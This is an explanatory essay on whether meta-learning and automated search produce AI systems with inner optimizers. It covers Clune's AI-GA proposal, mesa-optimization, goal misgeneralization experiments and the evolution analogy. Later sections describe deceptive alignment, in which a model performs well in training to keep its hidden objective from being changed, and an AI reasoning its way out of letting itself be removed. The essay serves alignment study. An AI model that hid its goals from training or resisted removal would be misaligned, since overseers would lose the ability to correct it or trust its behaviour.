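# The worry that meta-learning and search produce AI systems with inner optimizers

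## Hand-designed and searched-for priors, and Jeff Clune's warnings of 2019

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting to data. Most systems today are neural networks, which turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output using many numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Before training can begin, someone has to choose the network's structure and the rule for how errors change the weights. Researchers have mostly made these choices by hand, but some would like to use an automated search instead.

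Since 2019, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have worried that such a search, if it covers enough candidates, may find a system that itself pursues a goal that nobody chose. The obvious alternative is to keep designing AI systems by hand. Whether that is safer depends on how well people understand the systems they design, which is unclear.

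A learner's *prior* is what it has built in before it sees any data. For a neural network, this is mainly the architecture (which parts connect to which) and the learning rule (how errors change the weights). For an animal or an artificial agent, it also includes innate drives such as hunger. Priors can carry a lot of information. For example, engineers often design image networks to apply the same small detector at every position in the picture. This builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears, so the network needs far fewer training pictures.

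Searching for a prior takes two loops, one inside the other. Suppose a researcher wants a good learning rule for recognizing handwritten characters, and will consider any rule of the form

$w_{t+1} = w_t - a\,g_t + b\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps and $g_t$ for the direction in which the error rises fastest. The number $a$ sets the size of each step, and $b$ sets how much of the previous step to repeat. A program picks a pair $(a, b)$, trains a fresh network with it on the Greek alphabet for $K$ steps, and records the error on characters the network has not seen. That training run is the *inner loop*. The *outer loop* repeats this with many pairs and many alphabets, keeping the pairs that did well and varying them. It searches for the $a$ and $b$ that minimize $\mathbb{E}_T[L_T(w_K)]$, the average over alphabets $T$ of the error after inner training.

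When the outer loop searches for only two numbers, this is ordinary tuning, and the researcher can read the result. If a neural network computes the update instead, the outer loop can find update rules that nobody would have written down. *Meta-learning* is the general name for training that produces a system able to learn new tasks.

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) describes two families of meta-learning. In one, the learning rule stays fixed and the outer loop finds starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. In the other, the outer loop trains a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself and so has a memory. The network's weights stay frozen while it works on a new task, so it learns only through changes in its activity. On simple tasks, such networks learned when to try something new and when to stick with what had worked. They also passed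 tests meant to detect planning with an internal model of the world, though Clune called the tests imperfect. The second family matters more for the alignment worry because no one wrote the inner learning algorithm and there is no readable code for it.

### Clune's proposal

Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, wanted to take this much further. Clune thought most of the field was on a *manual path* to general AI, meaning AI about as smart as humans or smarter. On this path, researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, and then somebody combines them into a working machine. Clune listed dozens of candidate blocks, from memory modules to planning algorithms, and noted that the most ambitious attempts to combine them had joined roughly six to thirteen. Combining them all might require something like an Apollo program, but academic science encourages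 small teams and frequent papers instead.

The alternative was an *AI-generating algorithm*, or AI-GA, which would automatically learn the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments. The case for it was partly historical. For years computer vision researchers wrote feature detectors by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook the handwritten detectors. By 2019 automated search had also found architectures that beat human designs on standard image benchmarks. Clune expected learned components to replace the remaining hand-designed ones too.

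Environments were the least explored part, and Clune thought they were the hardest. An agent can get very good at Go by playing against itself, but this will never teach it to drive. So Clune proposed that an algorithm should invent the environments too. The algorithm might earn reward for making environments where agents trained in earlier ones learn faster than beginners but still have something to learn.

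People tended to call this an evolutionary approach. Clune objected that the outer loop could equally use gradient-based methods or Bayesian optimization, a statistical technique for choosing which candidate to test next. He also admitted that his objection was partly tactical, since many machine learning researchers had dismissed evolutionary methods. The distinction also matters for safety, because most of the dangers below come from leaving the design to a search, and changing the search method would not remove them.

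An AI-GA would still have some priors chosen by researchers, who would select materials such as the kinds of artificial neuron available. The bet was that a slow and inefficient outer loop could produce an inner learner with strong priors of its own, which would learn from a few examples as people do. Clune thought this path was somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain because it needed far more computation than anyone had.

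### The dangers

Clune's largest concern was that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process. Someone might combine the right ingredients with an amount of computation that had previously achieved little, and the first scientist to produce general AI this way might only find out afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but considered a large sudden step possible. The manual path seemed safer to him in this respect, because no amount of computation spent on recognizing images, playing Go or generating text would suddenly produce a sentient machine. Later developments weaken that contrast if "sentient" is replaced with "generally capable", since the most general systems so far grew out of models trained to generate text.

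Some early readers' judgment of the proposal depended on how sudden the step would be. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, covered the proposal in issue no. 63 (2019). In the comments, one reader could not fit AI-GAs into any of the success stories then current in AI safety. A respondent agreed that the plan as written looked bad because of the abrupt jump, but doubted that the jump would happen. The respondent thought it more likely that the computation would keep yielding somewhat better learning algorithms, and that at some point one of them would try to deceive people and fail. People would then fix the problem, abandon the approach, or restrict themselves to less capable systems. The respondent also expected the systems to have "weird alien drives" by default.

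This hope depends on a system attempting deception before it is good at it, on people recognizing the attempt as deception, and on a repair that removes the tendency to deceive. A repair that only made the deception less clumsy would make things worse. Gradual progress makes the first condition more likely but doesn't help much with the other two.

People also disagreed about how hard the plan would be to carry out. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter's opinion on the paper, thought that the complexity of the real world had been crucial to the evolution of intelligence and would be very difficult to simulate. One commenter on the newsletter answered that a competent team with 10 to 100 million dollars could build a rich enough world, since one person had made the core of the game Minecraft in two years of spare time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that most of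 the complexity a creature faces comes from other creatures, which a simulation full of agents supplies automatically. Christiano's argument seems better than the commenter's, because the cost of a game is a poor guide to which features of a world a learner needs, though neither of them gave evidence on that point.

The second danger was that an AI-GA's products would share human values less than a machine that people had assembled piece by piece. Clune expected this because the designers would have less control. A researcher who tried to speed up the search by copying nature's "red in tooth and claw" competition in a simulated world might, without intending to, get an AI prone to violence, jealousy or deceit, because those traits helped its ancestors survive there. If such competition were faster, or people believed it was, some organizations would have a reason to use it anyway. The risk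 from competition comes from the environments, so a search for architectures alone, tested on harmless tasks, would avoid it.

People who work with simulated evolution already knew that selection finds unexpected ways to score well. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Joel Lehman (2019) described how Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. Sims rewarded forward motion, and early attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that scored by falling over. Experimenters usually handle such failures by trial and error, patching the score, looking for the next exploit, and patching again. Because these failures happen before the polished experiment, researchers often leave them out of their papers, and Lehman suspected that the field therefore underrates the problem. In simulation a failed attempt wastes only time. Trial and error is much less reassuring when the system acts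 in the world or its exploit is hard to see.

A year later, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) considered what is different about *open-ended search*, which keeps producing new and varied things without one fixed target. They distinguished three levels. The experimenter has an ideal objective, such as a beneficial general AI. The algorithm has explicit incentives, which drive the search. If the search produces agents that learn, those agents have incentives of their own. In ordinary machine learning the first two levels are close, since someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce what the experimenter wants. In evolution, for example, the explicit incentives were survival and reproduction, yet they led to intelligence.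 The designer's intention can therefore be lost between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives, or between those incentives and the agents' own, and the first gap is wider than usual in open-ended search.

Shah's opinion on the original proposal concerned the second gap. Shah wrote that AI-GAs closely mirror mesa-optimization, in which a training process produces an *inner optimizer* (or mesa-optimizer), a model that itself searches for outputs that score high on some internal objective. The only difference was that Clune intended to produce a powerful inner optimizer, while alignment researchers were treating one as an accident to avoid. Intending it might help a little, since the designers would know to look for it, but they would still have to find out what its objective is.

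Ecoffet and colleagues were less sure that it is always bad for an agent's goals to differ from what the search selected for. People use birth control, and they pursue justice, art and love well past the point where these help them reproduce. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans went beyond what evolution selected for. Most alignment work aims to tie an AI tightly to a stated objective, which would be a mistake if that objective is only a crude stand-in for what people want. The point about crude objectives is fair, but they judged the human case by human values, and an agent that went beyond its training in some other direction would presumably approve of the result too.

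Clune's third danger was that people would not understand what they had made. Researchers probably better understand a system they build module by module, in line with Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create. An AI-GA would more likely produce a very large black box. Clune conceded that the neural networks of 2019 were already inscrutable, though tiny compared with what general AI would probably require, and that larger ones might be so opaque that any extra opacity of an AI-GA would not matter. People might eventually understand these systems, but for safety they have to do so at about the time they are building very powerful AI.

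Clune's concession has wider implications than he drew from it. Elsewhere in the same paper, he argues against the manual path because its builders would have to debug dozens or hundreds of interacting parts, each of them probably a black box. They would have assembled the machine by hand without understanding its individual parts. The claim that designers keep more control over values on the manual path also assumes that they know what the parts do. Only the worries about sudden arrival and competitive environments are unaffected.

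Searched-for systems still look harder to understand in one respect. Methods for looking inside neural networks often fit particular architectures and need a lot of manual work. Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out that if a search invents a new architecture, people may have to start over, and neuroscience shows how long it can take to understand an evolved brain. They asked for interpretability methods that work automatically on unfamiliar designs.

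### Publishing anyway

Clune was also concerned about the agents themselves. Evolution caused an untold amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and a simulation that copied it might make artificial agents suffer too, if they can feel. Clune left open whether to ban such research or weigh the suffering against the benefits of general AI, and remarked that even raising these questions was risky for a scientific career.

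Clune gave several reasons for publicizing AI-GAs despite the dangers. Technology does more good than harm on balance, although this one might be an exception. Society can prepare for a danger only if it knows about it. And if AI-GAs are the fastest way to general AI, people will pursue them regardless, since Clune struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after becoming able to. Clune acknowledged that very intelligent people disagreed with the decision to publish. The last two reasons support telling people about AI-GAs. They give much weaker support to the paper's other request, that society invest substantially more in building them, which rests on Clune's judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks.

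The paper called for safety research specific to AI-GAs and for constant contact between the two research communities. Shah regretted that it offered no ideas for reducing the risks. Lehman observed that the safety agendas popular at the time came from a field that optimizes explicit objectives, and that they might not apply to a process that mainly generates variety.

Ecoffet and colleagues compared the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy. They offered few confident recommendations but proposed several experiments. One is to run a search for a while, split it into copies that differ only in their random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. If they diverge widely, nobody can predict the search's products from its starting conditions. Another is to train a controller to set the search's incentives based on an exact statement of the goal, which would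 test whether anyone could steer the search even with the goal fully specified. A third would test whether a search can produce everything on a list of desirable results without producing anything on a list of forbidden ones.

They also looked at how people have fared with evolution itself, and the record is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. The foxes are the more encouraging case for anyone who hopes to correct a system after search has produced it, but foxes do not pretend to be tame. Selecting artificial agents for honest behavior may produce honest agents, or agents that behave honestly whenever someone is checking, and someone who selects on behavior alone cannot tell which.

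## The 2019 theory of inner optimizers and how its claims have fared

Training a neural network selects for outputs that score well, regardless of how the network produces them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what could go wrong if the trained network is itself an optimizer. They argued that training on varied tasks favors such networks, that a network's objective may differ from the one it was trained on, and that a capable enough network might conceal the difference.

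"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, because training searched for their weights and the trained classifier computes its answer without searching.

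Nobody can establish that a network is an optimizer under this definition just by watching what it does. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that there was no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that people could not yet inspect networks well enough to check for one. They also assumed that a system that searches will have coherent goals, though they were unsure whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. The assumption matters a lot because their underlying worry is about systems that push the world in a consistent and unsafe direction, by whatever mechanism.

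*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the training process the *base optimizer* and its score the *base objective*. It also distinguishes meta-optimization from mesa-optimization. In meta-optimization, optimizing is the assigned task, as when an outer loop looks for a good learning rule. In mesa-optimization, the task could be anything, and training finds a model that searches because searching helps. The paper considered the closest existing case of mesa-optimization to be meta-learning with recurrent networks whose weights stay frozen, as in Wang and colleagues' *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* and Duan and colleagues' *RL²*.

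### Do diverse tasks favor inner search?

Training can produce good behavior by tuning a set of rules of thumb, or the model can compute what to do in each case as it arises. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess has too many positions for that, and the strongest chess programs in 2019 used a search procedure written by people.

Hubinger and colleagues put this into a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the set of remaining candidates in half. The base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of task, each needing a completely different policy. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a model that does $x$ bits of search on whatever task it faces. It has to divide the remainder among all the tasks. The best choice is the $x$ that maximizes

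$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$

Tuning is divided by $N$, but inner search is not. The paper does not specify $f$. Suppose for illustration that $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$, so that each further bit of inner search uses up more of $P$ than the last.

| Kinds of task ($N$) | Best $x$ | Bits per task with inner search | Bits per task without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
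| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Inner search is hardly worthwhile with 10 kinds of task. With 1,000, the formula would favor an $x$ of 500, but the budget is only 100, so inner search uses all of it and leaves nothing for tuning.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on $f$. If every extra bit of inner search doubled the optimization needed, so that $f(x) = 2^x$, the best choice for 1,000 tasks would be about 10.5 bits, for a total of about 19 bits per task, against 10 without inner search. Real tasks also have much in common, so one rule of thumb often works for many of them, which makes tuning more useful than it is in the model. I therefore take the model as an argument only about the direction of the effect, which is roughly how its inventors presented it.

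Another argument for expecting inner optimizers is that training tends to favor simple models, and a search procedure can be shorter than the list of instructions it replaces. For example, a method for solving mazes takes far less space to write down than every turn in a huge maze. A penalty on running time would instead favor stored rules, which are faster than searching.

The simplicity argument is stronger for priors found by search. Ordinary training sets each weight directly, whereas evolution selects DNA, which determines a brain's wiring only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of bottleneck an *information funnel*. A search over architectures may have one too, because it has to learn a single policy for creating architectures that work on every problem it is given. The funnel would add to the pressure for compact, general procedures such as search. If this hypothesis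 is right, an AI-GA is more likely than ordinary training to produce inner optimizers.

The evidence is better on whether ordinary training can produce inner search at all. It comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a recurrent network with three layers that run three times before each move. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions earn, and gave it neither a planning procedure nor a built-in model of the game. Its success rate nevertheless rose by 4.7% when it had six extra steps to compute before moving, which suggested that it was planning.

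In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of the network on 900,000 levels and fitted simple linear models, called probes, to predict future moves from its internal activity. The probe for boxes predicted at least 90% of their moves 50 steps in advance. When the researchers edited the activity to change the predicted direction, they could redirect the box in 82.5% of cases, counting a case as a success if any of the alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end. The agent also sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level, although each step reduced its reward. The network had apparently learned to use these detours as extra time to compute, since its plan improved faster than usual during them, and forcing it to stay idle for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early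 ones.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such plans control behavior over a whole level. They made levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Then they edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of levels, and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of levels. During training, the plans emerged at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

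The 2019 definition requires search, and a network can have a plan without searching for one. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because they found no values attached to competing plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the mechanism and reached a different conclusion. Certain channels of the network each hold a map of the board for one direction, and activity at a square means that a box there will go in that direction. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative activity, which travels back along a path and erases it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

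Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that carry paths cut the success rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks. By strengthening the weights that extend paths, they got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. Their account of a learned algorithm is unusually detailed, although they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

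Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that inner optimizers that act in an environment exist. The network they studied generates competing paths and chooses between them, which seems enough to count as search. Whether it explicitly represents an objective is less clear. The strength of a path works somewhat like an estimate of its value, but it doesn't depend on the path's length, even though the reward penalizes every step. The network tends to choose short paths because they tend to connect a box to a target first, so part of its objective is in the timing of the search and isn't represented as a score. A strict reader of the 2019 definition could call this a borderline case.

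Even a borderline case matters for the choice between designing and searching, because people designed the architecture and learning rule by hand, and a search procedure that nobody programmed still appeared. The result is not evidence about the information funnel, because training set the weights directly, and it doesn't test how inner search grows with the variety of tasks. People use Sokoban because it requires planning, and Bush and colleagues left open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

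Researchers have also used "mesa-optimization" for something milder. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) found that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learned to fit a small model to the sequence they were processing. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) designed language models of up to a billion parameters to do such fitting. This is optimization, but it only chooses numbers that reduce the error on data already in the input, so it does not give a system a preference for one state of the world over another.

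### Does the inner objective match the base objective?

Hubinger and colleagues ask what objective an inner optimizer would have if training produced one. Their example is a maze in which every door happens to be red, and the training score rewards reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same score in training, and they behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The agent that seeks red things is *pseudo-aligned* because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not beyond it.

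More training in the same mazes would not help. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the behavior they produce, the base optimizer picks

$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{inner}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$

The inner objective $O_{\text{inner}}$ affects the score only through the system's behavior. If two inner objectives lead to the same behavior in training, they get the same score, and which one the system ends up with depends on the training process's other biases, such as a bias toward simplicity.

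There are reasons to think training will often favor the wrong objective. Many objectives fit the training data, and some of the unintended ones will probably be simpler than the intended one. A stand-in objective can also save computation, because an agent that directly values something useful doesn't have to work out each time why it is useful. In other cases the agent behaves well only because it is mistaken. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns more physics, and then its behavior changes even though its surroundings have not.

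In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran something close to the red-door experiment. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to new situations but its goal does not.

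"The end of the level" could still mean several things, so the researchers made the end wall passable to narrow it down. The agent went through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far, so "move right" fits its behavior better than "go to the wall". The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, had learned a different stand-in for the coin. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on those values. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, though the training reward had not indicated whether color or shape mattered.

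The failure was easy to reduce in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the new levels without reward information from them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores a more general remedy, training to minimize the worst-case shortfall, so that rare levels count even if they hardly affect the average.

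Varying the coin's position was an obvious remedy because the researchers knew which two goals training had failed to distinguish. For a system with many tasks, somebody would first have to think of such goals or find a way to generate them automatically. Hubinger and colleagues estimated that if training reaches shorter objectives first, the number of rival objectives to rule out grows exponentially with the length of the intended objective.

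The CoinRun experiment only partly supports the claim about inner objectives, because Langosco and colleagues did not show that their agents search. An agent with a reflex to run right and jump over things would have behaved the same way. In Sokoban, researchers found something like search, but only a harmless difference between the agent's preferences and the reward. The dangerous case requires both search and a wrong objective, because a system that searches can find new ways to pursue that objective, while a reflex only repeats the same behavior. These experiments show that each can arise in ordinary training, and it would be surprising if they never occurred together.

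### Deceptive alignment

More varied training works by exposing bad objectives, so it helps only if a bad objective causes bad behavior during training. Hubinger and colleagues' last claim is that a model with a bad objective might instead do well in training to keep that objective from being changed. They call this *deceptive alignment*.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend past the next change to its weights, or the model would have no reason to care what the change does. The model must have some idea that training is selecting for an objective and what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something the model does.

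The paper's example is a small grid with two marked corners, A and B. Training rewards reaching A, but the agent's own objective is to reach B as many times as possible. Only the first two of the five episodes are training. If the agent goes to B during training, the base optimizer permanently changes its objective to reaching A. An agent that goes to B immediately therefore reaches it only once, while one that goes to A in both training episodes and then switches reaches B three times. During training, the second agent behaves exactly like one that wants A. Even an agent that could not tell the episodes apart would do slightly better by going to B at random some of the time than by always going there.

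The example assumes that the agent already knows all this. In a real system, the outcome would depend partly on whether training corrects the model's objective before the model understands the base objective and its own situation. If it does, the model has nothing left to hide. Otherwise, the model starts to behave well for strategic reasons, which removes most of the pressure on its objective. Further training could then improve the model's abilities without correcting its goal. However, a deceptive model has to spend computation watching for a chance to pursue its own objective, which puts it at some disadvantage against a model that has the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues did not know how large that disadvantage would be, and on a difficult task it could be small.

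In 2019 this was entirely hypothetical. One of the ingredients, some understanding of being selected, has since appeared in the written reasoning of language models, which gives researchers some view of how the models reach an answer. OpenAI reported that by the end of one course of reinforcement learning, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that it was hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model may also recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

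This evidence bears only on the second condition. It does not show that any of the models had an objective that extended beyond the next update to its weights, or that any of them expected the threat of modification to end. A model can also reason about how a test is scored without having a hidden goal. But a model with a hidden goal would have good reason to keep it out of its written reasoning, so finding no sign of one there would not be very reassuring.

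## The comparison with human evolution, 2021 to 2026

Humans are the only known case of evolution producing an inner optimizer with great general ability. Natural selection is the outer loop, and it selects for *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how well an organism's genes spread through its own reproduction and that of its relatives. But the humans it produced mostly want things like good food, sex, friendship and status, and many use contraception. So selecting minds by some standard need not produce minds that care about it.

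Hubinger and colleagues used evolution only as an analogy and as proof that inner optimizers can arise. Later writers drew stronger predictions from it. Some expect an AI's abilities to jump suddenly, as human abilities did, and some expect it to have objectives nobody chose. Evidence for a sudden jump is not evidence about objectives, since an AI could become capable slowly and still have the wrong ones.

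### Would people leave the design to a search?

An early objection was that people will not build general AI the way evolution built brains. Steve Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, split the analogy into three parts: people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one; the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so the programmers don't know how the result learns; and the inner algorithm is the general AI by itself, able to work out new things without the outer one. Byrnes thought general AI might well have two of these features but probably not all three. People would still be the designers if the search only adjusted a few settings in a learning algorithm they wrote. And if the outer algorithm kept running while the system was in use, the two algorithms together would resemble a person learning over a lifetime.

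Byrnes preferred to compare evolution to the engineers who write the code for training an AI, the human genome to that code, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained system.

Part of the case is historical. Engineers who wanted to fly studied wings and air rather than breeding simulated birds, and people directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. Byrnes thought this was because automated search is good for programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write, such as image classifiers. A single run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the principles are fairly simple.

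Time is another obstacle. If each candidate needs months to learn about the world before anyone can score it, the outer loop gets only dozens of bits of information, which is enough to tune a human design but not to invent a new one. Programmers would also look at each result and fix the algorithm themselves instead of waiting for the search. An algorithm found this way would also run slowly. A neural network, for example, has to sort a list by multiplying matrices, which is possibly orders of magnitude slower than ordinary code.

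Clune's prediction that learned components would replace hand-designed ones relied heavily on the example of computer vision. But in computer vision, people wrote the learning algorithm and the algorithm found the features, which is the division of labor that Byrnes expected to continue. Whether people still write the leading learning algorithms by themselves depends partly on what the automated searches of 2025 and 2026 have found.

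Byrnes also thought the analogy might hold if an outer algorithm produced an inner one that already knew a lot about the world and could extend that knowledge indefinitely on its own. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, met at least part of this description. Byrnes doubted that training would get much further, because it does little to reward learning how to learn from a textbook when the system already knows what is in it. He called this probably the weakest link in his argument, and it has become more important as language models do more of their work by reasoning at length about the material they are given.

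Byrnes expected very difficult inner alignment problems whether people wrote the learning algorithm by hand or found it by search, and he had no idea which route would make it easier to build safe AI.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known prediction of a sudden jump came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expected some team eventually to train an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need training on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without evolution having selected them for rocket engineering. At the same time, its alignment would be shallow and would fail to generalize. Soares called this the *sharp left turn*.

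Soares argued that training draws systems toward the same general abilities, but that nothing comparable draws them toward the objective their designers had in mind. In his view, many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately because a simple logical structure underlies them, much as arithmetic underlies every way of sharing out apples. He compared this structure to a well that a system slides into once training pushes it far enough. But the structure doesn't determine what the system optimizes for, so a system can reason excellently in pursuit of almost any objective.

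Better reasoning could also undo earlier successes in training. Suppose a team trains an AI in many games to let certain characters remove it from the game, and it always complies. Once it reasons well enough, it may work out that staying in the game helps with nearly any goal, which would conflict with its trained habit of complying.

The argument gives a good reason not to expect alignment by default, but it doesn't show that training will give a system the wrong objective. A system that already had the intended objective would have a reason to protect it as its reasoning improved. Soares would presumably answer that before the sharp left turn, the system has only a collection of habits and no objective firm enough to protect.

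Soares said that he could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence or saw AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He could not say in advance which levels, and only hoped to recognize them. A full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He said it would be little evidence either way if a language model answered moral questions as well as it answered other questions. Since he never specified the levels, nobody can say whether the models of 2026 have already passed one that should have counted against his view.

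Soares knew of the objection that humans owe their success to culture, but chose not to debate it. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) built a detailed case on that objection. In most species, an animal learns a great deal during its life, but all of that learning is lost when it dies. Only genes carry information to the next generation, and selection changes them slowly. Human culture lets each generation pass on some of what it has learned.

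Pope estimated how much difference this makes. If a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, the number of updates per generation is

$2 \times 20 \times (3.15 \times 10^7) \approx 1.2\text{ billion}$

where the number in brackets is the seconds in a year. Evolution takes one step in that time. If only 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into lasting culture, culture still advances

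$\frac{1.2 \times 10^9}{10^4} = 120{,}000$

times as fast as genes, which Pope rounds to 100,000. The calculation treats one brain update as worth one step of evolution, which is a guess, although Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more. The conclusion survives large errors. If the ratio were a thousand times smaller, culture would still be about a hundred times faster.

On this account, humans pulled ahead because culture preserved what brains learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost. Their brains did not suddenly become much better. Pope argued that AI developers have no such loss to prevent, because they put most of their computation into one large training run, whereas evolution spread it over countless small learners that all died. Each leading model also uses far more computation than the one before, so reusing all the earlier computation would speed up progress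 much less than culture did for humans.

### Pope's conditions and Clune's proposal

Pope wrote that for AI to make a jump through the same mechanism as humans did, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner optimizer whose own training objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer loop, and let it run without supervision from the outer loop. He compared this to building cars with land mines for hubcaps.

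This reply is a strong argument against predictions of a jump from ordinary training. But it depends on nobody training AI by searching over learners that each start from scratch, and Clune's AI-GA proposal is to do something very close to that.

As Shah noted, an AI-GA creates an inner optimizer deliberately. Whether the inner optimizer's objective omits human values depends on what the search controls. If researchers search only for an architecture and a learning rule, they can still write the score that the inner optimizer trains on and base it on human judgments. If the search also sets the inner optimizer's innate drives, or produces a recurrent network that learns only through its activity, nobody writes the inner objective. Putting human values into the outer score might not be enough, because evolution's outer score was fitness, yet the brain's own training signals don't include it.

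An inner learner's surroundings can also affect what it comes to value. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that early humans could observe nothing that would let them infer that DNA exists or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To care about fitness, they would have needed the whole concept built in. Agents that learn in simulated worlds without people would likewise have no evidence of human values, while agents that learn from human writing would have some.

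The ratio of inner to outer optimization depends on how long each learner lives. To match evolution's ratio, the search for a learning rule described earlier would need roughly a billion inner steps, $K$. Pope doubted that anyone would find this worthwhile. He cited a well-known meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and a later study that got about the same performance after removing almost all of that computation. Those were small tasks, and an AI-GA is meant to produce learners that keep learning much longer. But Byrnes's point about waiting applies, because the longer each learner lives, the fewer learners researchers can try. An AI-GA therefore moves closer to Pope's condition but doesn't need a ratio anywhere near billions.

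The simplest version of Clune's proposal leaves the learners unsupervised, because its outer loop uses only the error after the last inner step, much as natural selection depends on how many descendants an animal leaves and not on what it was thinking. The proposal does not require this, and researchers could add checks during each learner's life and halt the search when a learner passes some level of ability. They would have to automate most of the checking, and the checks would be only as good as people's understanding of unfamiliar designs.

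Although Pope does not list it, his explanation also requires that learning be wasted for a long time before it starts to accumulate. In Clune's scheme for inventing environments, agents carry what they learned in earlier environments into later ones, so learning would accumulate from the start and any sudden jump would be smaller. The AI-GA most likely to repeat the human jump would copy nature closely, with agents that die without passing on what they learned until, at some point, they begin to teach one another. Pope's argument thus gives a reason to avoid such worlds that is separate from Clune's worry about competition in them.

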